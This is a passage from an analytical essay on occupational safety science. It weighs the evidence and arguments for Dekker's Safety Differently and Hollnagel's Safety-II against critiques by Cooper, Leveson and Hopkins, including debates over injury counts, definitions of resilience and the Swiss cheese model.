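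In *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) found 16 tools for learning from success, but few of the studies examined patient outcomes. One exception was a British acute medical unit where staff met to work out why a case had gone well and how to make that happen more reliably. Cardiac arrests there reportedly fell by more than half, although the two rates in the paper do not match that figure. The result is encouraging for Safety-II, but it comes from a single unit, and a hospital can hold such meetings without removing any rules.

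### Dekker's case against counting injuries

Dekker does not seem to have replied to Cooper's article directly. One response, SafetyRisk (2022), came from a separate school called the Social Psychology of Risk. But Dekker had been arguing for years against the kind of measure Cooper wants.

In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, Dekker (2006) argues that organisations make serious decisions using error counts that are not much better than the deliberately silly calculation he opens with. He uses published estimates of deaths from medical error to calculate that up to one in seven American doctors accidentally kills a patient each year, while one in 53,000 gun owners accidentally kills someone, which would make doctors 7,500 times as dangerous. The comparison ignores, among other things, that doctors treat people who are already ill.

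He also describes a study in which psychologists and air traffic controllers watched the same control room and counted errors. Their totals differed substantially, and they noticed few of the same errors. The controllers doing the work said that many of these "errors" were deliberate strategies for handling problems the observers had not seen.

This is a strong argument against counting errors, but a weaker one against counting injuries, since observers are much more likely to agree on whether someone has broken an arm. Cooper complains that companies suppress incident reports and play down how serious injuries are, but he still wants to keep injury counts, alongside measures of what a company is doing to prevent harm.

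In 2021 Dekker and Michael Tooma, of the law firm Clyde & Co, proposed a "capacity index" to replace incident-based measures. OHS Professional (2021), an Australian trade magazine, observed that boards often like injury rates because they are simple. A measure of capacities might give a board more information, but first someone has to show that companies with higher scores hurt fewer people. Cooper points out that the Australian construction industry has used "positive performance indicators" since 1994, and that researchers have rarely found reliable links between them and safety outcomes.

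Dekker does not consistently reject counts of harm. If he rejected them all, it would be hard to test his programme. His Finnish example works only if deaths are a better guide to safety than reported incidents, and he has argued that safety bureaucracy doubled over two decades while fatal accidents in many areas stayed level. Oberg's trial used lost-time injuries. Dekker can fairly ask critics to use figures that are hard to manipulate, but if he uses deaths as evidence against conventional safety, he should let critics judge his own approach by them too.

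In a 2018 essay reprinted in SafetyRisk's *Letting Go of Safety, Differently*, Dekker declines to give procedural steps for Safety Differently, saying that following someone else's steps would turn it back into Safety-I. This also makes the approach harder to test, because if every company invents its own version, advocates can always blame a failure on the version. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying in advance what a company will do, as Oberg largely did. Dekker also claims in the essay that Safety-II rests on decades of scholarship in psychology, sociology and other fields. That scholarship may make the ideas plausible, but it doesn't show whether they will prevent injuries.

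### What his colleagues concede

Dekker's colleagues are franker about the lack of evidence. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) argue that safety researchers produce many theories and very few good tests of what works. They say companies adopt ideas before anyone has tested them, and researchers then spend years elaborating those ideas. They criticise behavioural safety and risk assessment on these grounds, but also resilience engineering and Safety-II. Drew Rae manages Dekker's laboratory and helped to supervise the Woolworths trial. In Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, he said, with Dekker listening, that he was "not remotely a fan" of the term Safety Differently.

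The manifesto supports Cooper's main complaint but denies that conventional safety is much better supported. Rae and his co-authors also doubt that researchers can directly test whether a practice makes work safer, because they have no reliable way to measure how likely most accidents are. They recommend testing the steps between a practice and its effect on safety. At Woolworths, for example, researchers might check whether staff without checklists spot more hazards and whether managers fix them sooner.

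They are probably right about rare disasters, but for more common injuries a direct test mainly requires more workplaces. If 500 stores averaged two lost-time injuries a year each, the expected annual total would be 1,000. On the assumptions used earlier, the difference between two years' totals would have a standard deviation of about 45 if the underlying risk stayed the same. A 10% fall, or 100 injuries, would stand out from that chance variation.

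### How good is the evidence for conventional safety?

Cooper contrasts the New View with decades of research on conventional methods. The best overview of that research is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022). They reviewed 100 studies, 16 of them randomised trials, and rated about a third as high quality. Their search ended in July 2015, shortly before the Woolworths trial began.

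*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found the largest effects for engineering controls, which remove a hazard or separate workers from it, especially when the protection doesn't depend on anyone deciding to use it. Measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation worked better than attempts to change individuals. Legislation and enforcement also helped, but less. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital programme that combined better flooring, ice removal, slip-resistant shoes and other changes reduced slips, trips and falls by 58%.

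The evidence was limited or insufficient for other conventional methods, including training, audits, certification and behaviour-based safety. Behaviour-based safety is Cooper's own field, and he calls it one of the most successful approaches in the history of safety science. Dyreborg and his co-authors found behavioural approaches less effective than engineering, and training ineffective without other measures.

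More recent work still lacks this evidence. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), the research institute RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published since 2015. Only three of 90 evaluations of safety training measured accident or injury rates. Most studies across the field measured less direct outcomes, such as attitudes or safety culture, and did not explain how changing them would prevent injuries.

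Cooper is right that conventional safety has the better evidence overall, but much of that evidence concerns physical protection and the law, which the Woolworths trial left in place. Dekker's main targets are paperwork, audits and compliance checks, for which there is much less evidence. That weakens the case for insisting on them. But as Lloyd's Register Foundation warns, a lack of evidence that something works is different from evidence that it doesn't, so this is not a reason to expect fewer injuries without them.

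Dekker has held "zero accident" programmes to a stricter standard. Many companies have adopted these programmes, whose supporters believe that all accidents are preventable. In 2017 Dekker objected that the programmes lacked empirical evidence, and that studies could not separate the effect of the zero target from everything else a company was doing. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, thought this a useful addition to the criticism of zero targets, and wanted proof that workplaces were becoming safer because of the target and not in spite of it. Dekker's second objection also applies to the engagement stores at Woolworths, where managers dropped the checklists, attended the workshops and began to get faster answers from head office, all in the same year.

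## Are the ideas clear, new and fair to earlier work?

Safety Differently would be easier to test if its terms had settled meanings. Dekker defines safety as the presence of positive capacities, and many of his ideas about those capacities come from resilience engineering, where researchers have never agreed on what resilience is.

### What resilience means

In 2015 David Woods, one of the field's founders, sorted the uses of the word into four groups. Herrera and colleagues summarise them:

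- Rebound is returning to a stable state after a disruption.
- Robustness is coping with increasing stress.
- Graceful extensibility is stretching performance when a surprise goes beyond what the system was ready for.
- Sustained adaptability is remaining able to adapt as conditions keep changing.

Suppose a hospital loses its power supply. It shows rebound if it is running normally the next morning, and robustness if its generators carry it through the kind of outage they were built for. It shows graceful extensibility if the outage outlasts the fuel and staff still find ways to keep patients on ventilators alive. Sustained adaptability would take years to observe. The hospital might show it by continuing to revise its plans as new threats appear. A manager who wants "more resilience" could therefore spend money on generators, spare staff or better planning. Woods thinks that calling robustness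 resilience is misleading and that the field's real contribution is graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

Cooper takes the variety of definitions as a sign that the concept is vague. He complains that Hollnagel regularly changes his definition of Safety-II, and that in 2020 Hollnagel announced a next step, Synesis, which merges safety, quality and production into one management system. But Cooper also observes that all the definitions emphasise adapting to disturbance or absorbing it, so the changes may matter less than he suggests.

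Cooper goes further in the highlights printed with his article. He reasons that resilience is a by-product of what a system does, not a property of the system, and that Safety-II therefore "cannot exist as a concept". This doesn't follow. A runner's pace is also something the runner does, yet anyone with a stopwatch can measure it. The real difficulty is that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure resilience.

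Leveson (2026) has a better objection to the phrase "go right". A chemical plant can meet its daily quota more often while releasing more pollution, so more things going right need not mean fewer things going wrong. Hollnagel could answer that a day on which the plant poisons its neighbours has not gone right. But then he needs a list of unacceptable outcomes, which brings him close to Safety-I. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, records this objection among several others without taking a side.

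Dekker can avoid the problem if he keeps to a definition from a paper he co-wrote. *Safety II professionals* (Provan et al., 2020) defines safety as a system's ability to perform its intended purpose "whilst preventing harm to persons". The polluting plant fails that definition however much it produces. Dekker's shorter formula, "the presence of positives", doesn't include the requirement to prevent harm.

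Some resilience researchers admit much of the confusion themselves. Herrera and her co-authors ask whether so many views of resilience will make the concept meaningless, and they note that people increasingly confuse Safety-II with resilience. They describe lines of research that are often unconnected, and a community that relies on a few prominent people and seldom criticises itself. They also report that Hollnagel based his well-known four "potentials" for resilience (anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning) on pragmatic reasoning instead of data. He later suggested adding others, such as planning and communicating.

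In *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026) found 484 conceptualisations of resilience in 88 review articles. They argue that the lack of an agreed definition holds back methods for measuring and improving resilience. They are optimistic, though, because they think many of the definitions are complementary. The definitions tend to combine something positive, a negative event, an action and some constraint on the action. The hospital in the power cut fits this pattern, but so does a family that buys fire insurance within its budget. Agreement this general gives a safety manager little to measure.

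Le Coze also finds the term "new view" ambiguous, because the same school produced several programmes, which he calls methodological, formal and critical. Herrera and her co-authors, adapting his earlier work, describe Hollnagel as a builder of models and methods, Woods as a formal theorist and Dekker as political. Cooper adds to the confusion by treating all three as one movement. Some of Dekker's practical proposals are clear, however, such as letting a supermarket drop every safety rule that the law does not require.

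### Cooper's argument about 99.9% success

Cooper also uses arithmetic to show the danger of concentrating on success. About 125 million Americans were working in 2019, and 5,333 people died from injuries at work. Cooper writes that if 99.9% of workers had remained unharmed, the other 125,000 could have died. He concludes that a focus on the negative may have prevented 119,667 deaths.

Cooper's multiplication is correct, although he misprints the actual death rate, which was about 0.004% of workers. But nobody had proposed 99.9% as a target. When advocates of Safety-II say that nearly all activity goes right, they mean to show how much managers could study, and Hollnagel's stated aim is for as many things as possible to go right. Cooper's result also depends entirely on the percentage he chose. At 99.99% the same calculation gives 12,500 deaths, and at 99% it gives 1.25 million.

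He also switches from counting activities to counting workers, and from failures of any kind to deaths. Someone who performs 5,000 tasks a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong will make about five mistakes and almost always survive them. The 119,667 is therefore the gap between the real figure and an arbitrary one, so it isn't evidence of what a focus on failures achieved.

Cooper is right that a success rate of 99.9% can be terrible if the failures kill people. He cites the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, who said this rate would mean two unsafe landings a day at O'Hare airport in Chicago. Anyone who studies successes must also keep studying failures. Hollnagel accepts this when he describes Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I.

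### Old practices and new emphasis

Cooper is more persuasive on novelty. Advocates of the New View say they recognise the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Cooper replies that, since the 1960s, analysts have examined such gaps when designing training or doing task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and studies how people perform them.

He finds precedents for positive capacities too. Since the 1970s and 1980s, companies have used "leading indicators", which measure preventive effort, such as the number of known hazards corrected. Dekker's example of saying no under pressure to produce resembles stop-work authority, the right of any worker to halt a dangerous job. European law has supported that right since 1989, and many companies promote it.

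Dekker and his co-authors concede much of this. Provan and colleagues include promoting stop-work authority in their list of what a conventional safety professional does. They trace the argument over central control back to organisational research in the 1960s, and say their own approach, guided adaptability, "is not a new idea". In *Pure Reason*, an essay he wrote after James Reason's death in 2025, Dekker says that compassion for front-line workers has been orthodox in human factors research since the 1940s.

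Resilience engineering also has a close predecessor. From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied "high-reliability organisations", which had good safety records in accident-prone settings. Like resilience engineers, they wanted to know why things went right. Haavik reports the objection that resilience engineering is hard to tell apart from this older work, and notes that few people have answered it with factual arguments.

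A change of emphasis can matter even without a new tool. Suppose a task analysis shows that mechanics regularly skip a step in a procedure. One manager retrains the mechanics, while another asks them whether the step is necessary and deletes it when they say it isn't. Both managers used the same method, but their mechanics now work under different rules.

Stop-work authority is a similar case. Provan and his co-authors object that it can shift responsibility for noticing danger from managers to front-line workers. They want managers to make "sacrifice judgements", giving up output or money when safety margins look thin. They even suggest that a company should celebrate a contract it lost because its bid included the cost of safety. Managers need no new technique to make these judgements, but a company could hand out stop-work cards for years without its managers ever making one.

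Cooper's own argument implies that emphasis matters. He says that the New View and Safety-I use the same methods but have opposite philosophies, and he warns that the new philosophy could hurt workers. If a change of philosophy can do harm while the methods stay the same, it could also do good. But he is right that sharing methods with Safety-I makes the New View harder to evaluate. When a company adopts the New View, uses conventional methods and then has fewer injuries, nobody can tell whether the philosophy or the methods caused the drop.

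Cooper's complaint that the New View has no methods of its own is partly fair. He says in his abstract that it has none, but later makes an exception for Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method. In "I Am Not a Policy Wonk", the 2018 essay that SafetyRisk reprinted, Dekker mentions several more, including micro-experiments and appreciative inquiry, which starts from what people already do well. But he refuses to give procedural steps, and he compares people who ask for a checklist to those who, in the psychologist Erich Fromm's phrase, "escape from freedom". A manager who asks which rules to drop first is asking a reasonable question, and Dekker's account of their motives doesn't help answer it.

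Provan and his co-authors are more useful. They set out seven activities for safety professionals:

- exploring everyday work
- supporting local practices
- reducing conflict between production and safety, and moving resources to where people need them
- passing information between departments
- developing scenarios of future operations
- helping managers make sacrifice judgements
- helping people learn from ordinary work as well as from surprises

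This is a real job description, and it answers part of Cooper's complaint. The hardest task in it is deciding which of the workers' adaptations to encourage and which to stop. The safety professional is supposed to recognise adaptations that increase risk, and act on them, before anyone is hurt. Provan and his co-authors acknowledge that this is difficult.

### The Swiss cheese model, Newton and Descartes

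In his book *Safety Differently*, Dekker treats Reason's Swiss cheese model as a prime example of what he calls the Cartesian-Newtonian view of accidents. Le Coze calls Dekker's case against Reason's legacy more radical than that of his predecessors. Hopkins examines the argument in detail and concludes that Dekker is wrong about both Newton and Reason.

Newton's third law states that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Dekker takes this to mean that every effect must have an equal cause, and objects that disasters can grow out of small, banal features of normal work. Hopkins replies that the law does not require causes and effects to be equal. When someone fires a gun, the law requires only that the trigger push back on the finger as hard as the finger pushes on the trigger. The pull need not be in any way equal to the death that follows.

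Dekker could drop the reference to Newton and say he was describing a habit of assuming that a big accident must have a big cause. Some investigators may have that habit, but they did not get it from the Swiss cheese model, in which several small holes can combine to cause a disaster.

Dekker also argues that the past never fully determines the future, and that this casts doubt on the value of working backwards from an accident to its causes. Hopkins thinks Dekker has confused sufficient causes, which guarantee an outcome, with necessary causes, without which the outcome would not have happened. Investigators who use Reason's model look for necessary causes, so they don't have to predict anything.

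The Falcon accident over Romania illustrates the difference. Leaving seat belts unfastened does not guarantee that anyone will die, and passengers do it every day. But if belts would have saved the seven people who died, the airline had a good reason to change its policy on the seat-belt sign. Hopkins adds that hindsight is an advantage for this purpose, because it lets investigators see what the people involved could not.

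Every accident has an endless number of necessary causes, including the victim's decision to go to work that day. Hopkins recommends concentrating on those that somebody can control. This is only a rough guide, but it gives investigators some idea of when to stop looking for causes, whereas Dekker gives them no such guide.

An investigator who says that one more barrier would have prevented an error assumes that the barrier would not have changed people's behaviour in other ways. One of Dekker's examples shows how this assumption can fail. Some hospitals tried to prevent medication errors by giving nurses vests that read "do not disturb", or by putting them in something like a phone booth. According to Dekker, this made the nurses easier to find, and people interrupted them more. He gives no figures, but the example is plausible.

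Barriers can fail together. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail at once only one time in a million. Suppose that a cut in the maintenance budget also disables all three together one time in 1,000. The overall risk rises to about one in 1,000, and improving any single barrier will barely reduce it. Hopkins accepts that barriers are often not independent, but says this is not a flaw in the Swiss cheese model. Investigators can trace all three failures back to the budget, but the familiar drawing of separate slices would not prompt them to.

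Dekker objects to Descartes's separation of mind from matter. He argues that investigators who think this way see a choice between mechanical failure and human error, so if no part broke, they blame a person and look no further. Hopkins answers that Reason's model requires investigators to explain the error. If a worker misread a dial, for example, they should ask whether it was badly lit.

A fuller diagram in Reason's 1997 book traces unsafe acts to workplace conditions and then to organisational decisions. It also allows for accidents in which front-line workers did nothing unsafe. Hopkins cites as examples the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, whose crews died because of decisions managers made before launch.

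Hopkins has the stronger argument here, and Dekker nearly concedes it. In his essay on Reason, Dekker quotes Reason as saying that operators tend to inherit defects from poor design, faulty maintenance and bad management. Someone who believed that would hardly have ended an investigation at human error. Yet Dekker repeats in the same essay that Reason's model was "locked in a Newtonian-Cartesian vision of the world". He does not mention Hopkins, who had published his criticism in 2023.

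He also makes a better objection, that the model is static. It shows the holes but not how they formed, so it cannot show an organisation's gradual drift towards danger. Hopkins points out that hidden weaknesses can lie dormant for years in Reason's account, but this does not explain how they developed. At Olympic Airways, staff came to distrust the "PITCH FEEL" light over about four years. The Swiss cheese model shows that distrust only as a hole in a slice, and an investigator would need the history of those four years to explain it.

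The version of the model a critic has in mind also matters. Larouzée and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, reconstructed the model's development to assess the critiques, drawing on conversations with Reason and his collaborator John Wreathall. Hopkins says the simpler drawing is better known, although it leaves out where the weaknesses come from. A manager who has seen only that drawing could easily use it in the way Dekker fears.

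### Is Safety-I a straw man?

Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of misrepresenting earlier work. In 2020 she wrote that his Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years, and called it a straw man. She repeated the charge in 2026. Hollnagel describes Safety-I as mainly reactive, but hospitals introduce infection control without waiting for a crisis, and engineers look for hazards before anything goes wrong.

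Leveson's examples show that Hollnagel exaggerates how reactive conventional safety is. But in a table in the 2026 paper, she writes that standard safety engineering attributes hazards to linear chains of failures and looks for a root cause. Dekker criticizes conventional safety for the same thing, and Leveson offers Safety-III partly as a remedy.

The label "Safety-I" is part of the problem. Haavik notes that Hollnagel invented it and that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses it, so the debate has had only one side. Cooper is an exception, because he defends "Safety-1" by name. But he includes leading indicators, employee engagement and ethics in it, so his version contains almost every sensible practice, while Hollnagel's leaves many of them out.

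Leveson says Hollnagel treated engineers unfairly, but Hopkins thinks she has treated Reason just as unfairly. She wrote that Reason had merely reinvented H. W. Heinrich's 1931 domino model, in which an injury is the last in a row of five dominoes that begins with a person's ancestry and social environment. Hopkins replies that each of Heinrich's dominoes knocks over the next, whereas in Reason's model the next barrier normally holds when one fails. Dekker makes the same comparison with Heinrich in his essay on Reason, so this reply applies to him too. But even if Leveson misread Reason, she may still be right about Hollnagel.

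Her charge applies less to Dekker's usual target, which is safety departments and their paperwork. Provan and his co-authors cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60% carried out tasks such as checking compliance, writing procedures and inspecting workplaces. They also count hazard analysis as part of Safety-I, so their version is less of a caricature than Hollnagel's. They say Safety-I rests on a belief that the plan for work is substantially complete and that all will be well if everyone follows it, but this claim is weaker because they cite nobody who believes it.

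Dekker's 2018 essay is much less fair. He writes that Safety-I is "perhaps an affair of the gut more than the brain" and that its rightness does not depend on evidence. He even says it offers "mobilizing passions", a phrase he takes from Robert Paxton, a historian of fascism. This may be true of some corporate safety slogans, but not of an engineer who calculates how often a valve will fail, or of the randomised trials of conventional safety measures that Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed.

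In other work, Dekker is closer to his critics than this essay suggests. Leveson warns that a run of successes makes people overconfident, and the positive capacities Dekker describes include doubting that past success guarantees future safety. Herrera and her co-authors report that he has also warned against treating every local adaptation as good for safety.

Provan, Dekker and their co-authors offer an explanation for the exaggeration. They say earlier writers on adaptability, among whom they list Dekker and Leveson, recognised the importance of control. But central control was so entrenched that these writers often contrasted their work with it, which strengthened the impression that companies had to choose between the two. The article describes guided adaptability as an extension of central control, but also calls it a "diametrically opposed alternative". A company that treated it as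 an extension would keep its hazard analysis and add to it, while one that treated it as an opposed alternative might throw the analysis out.
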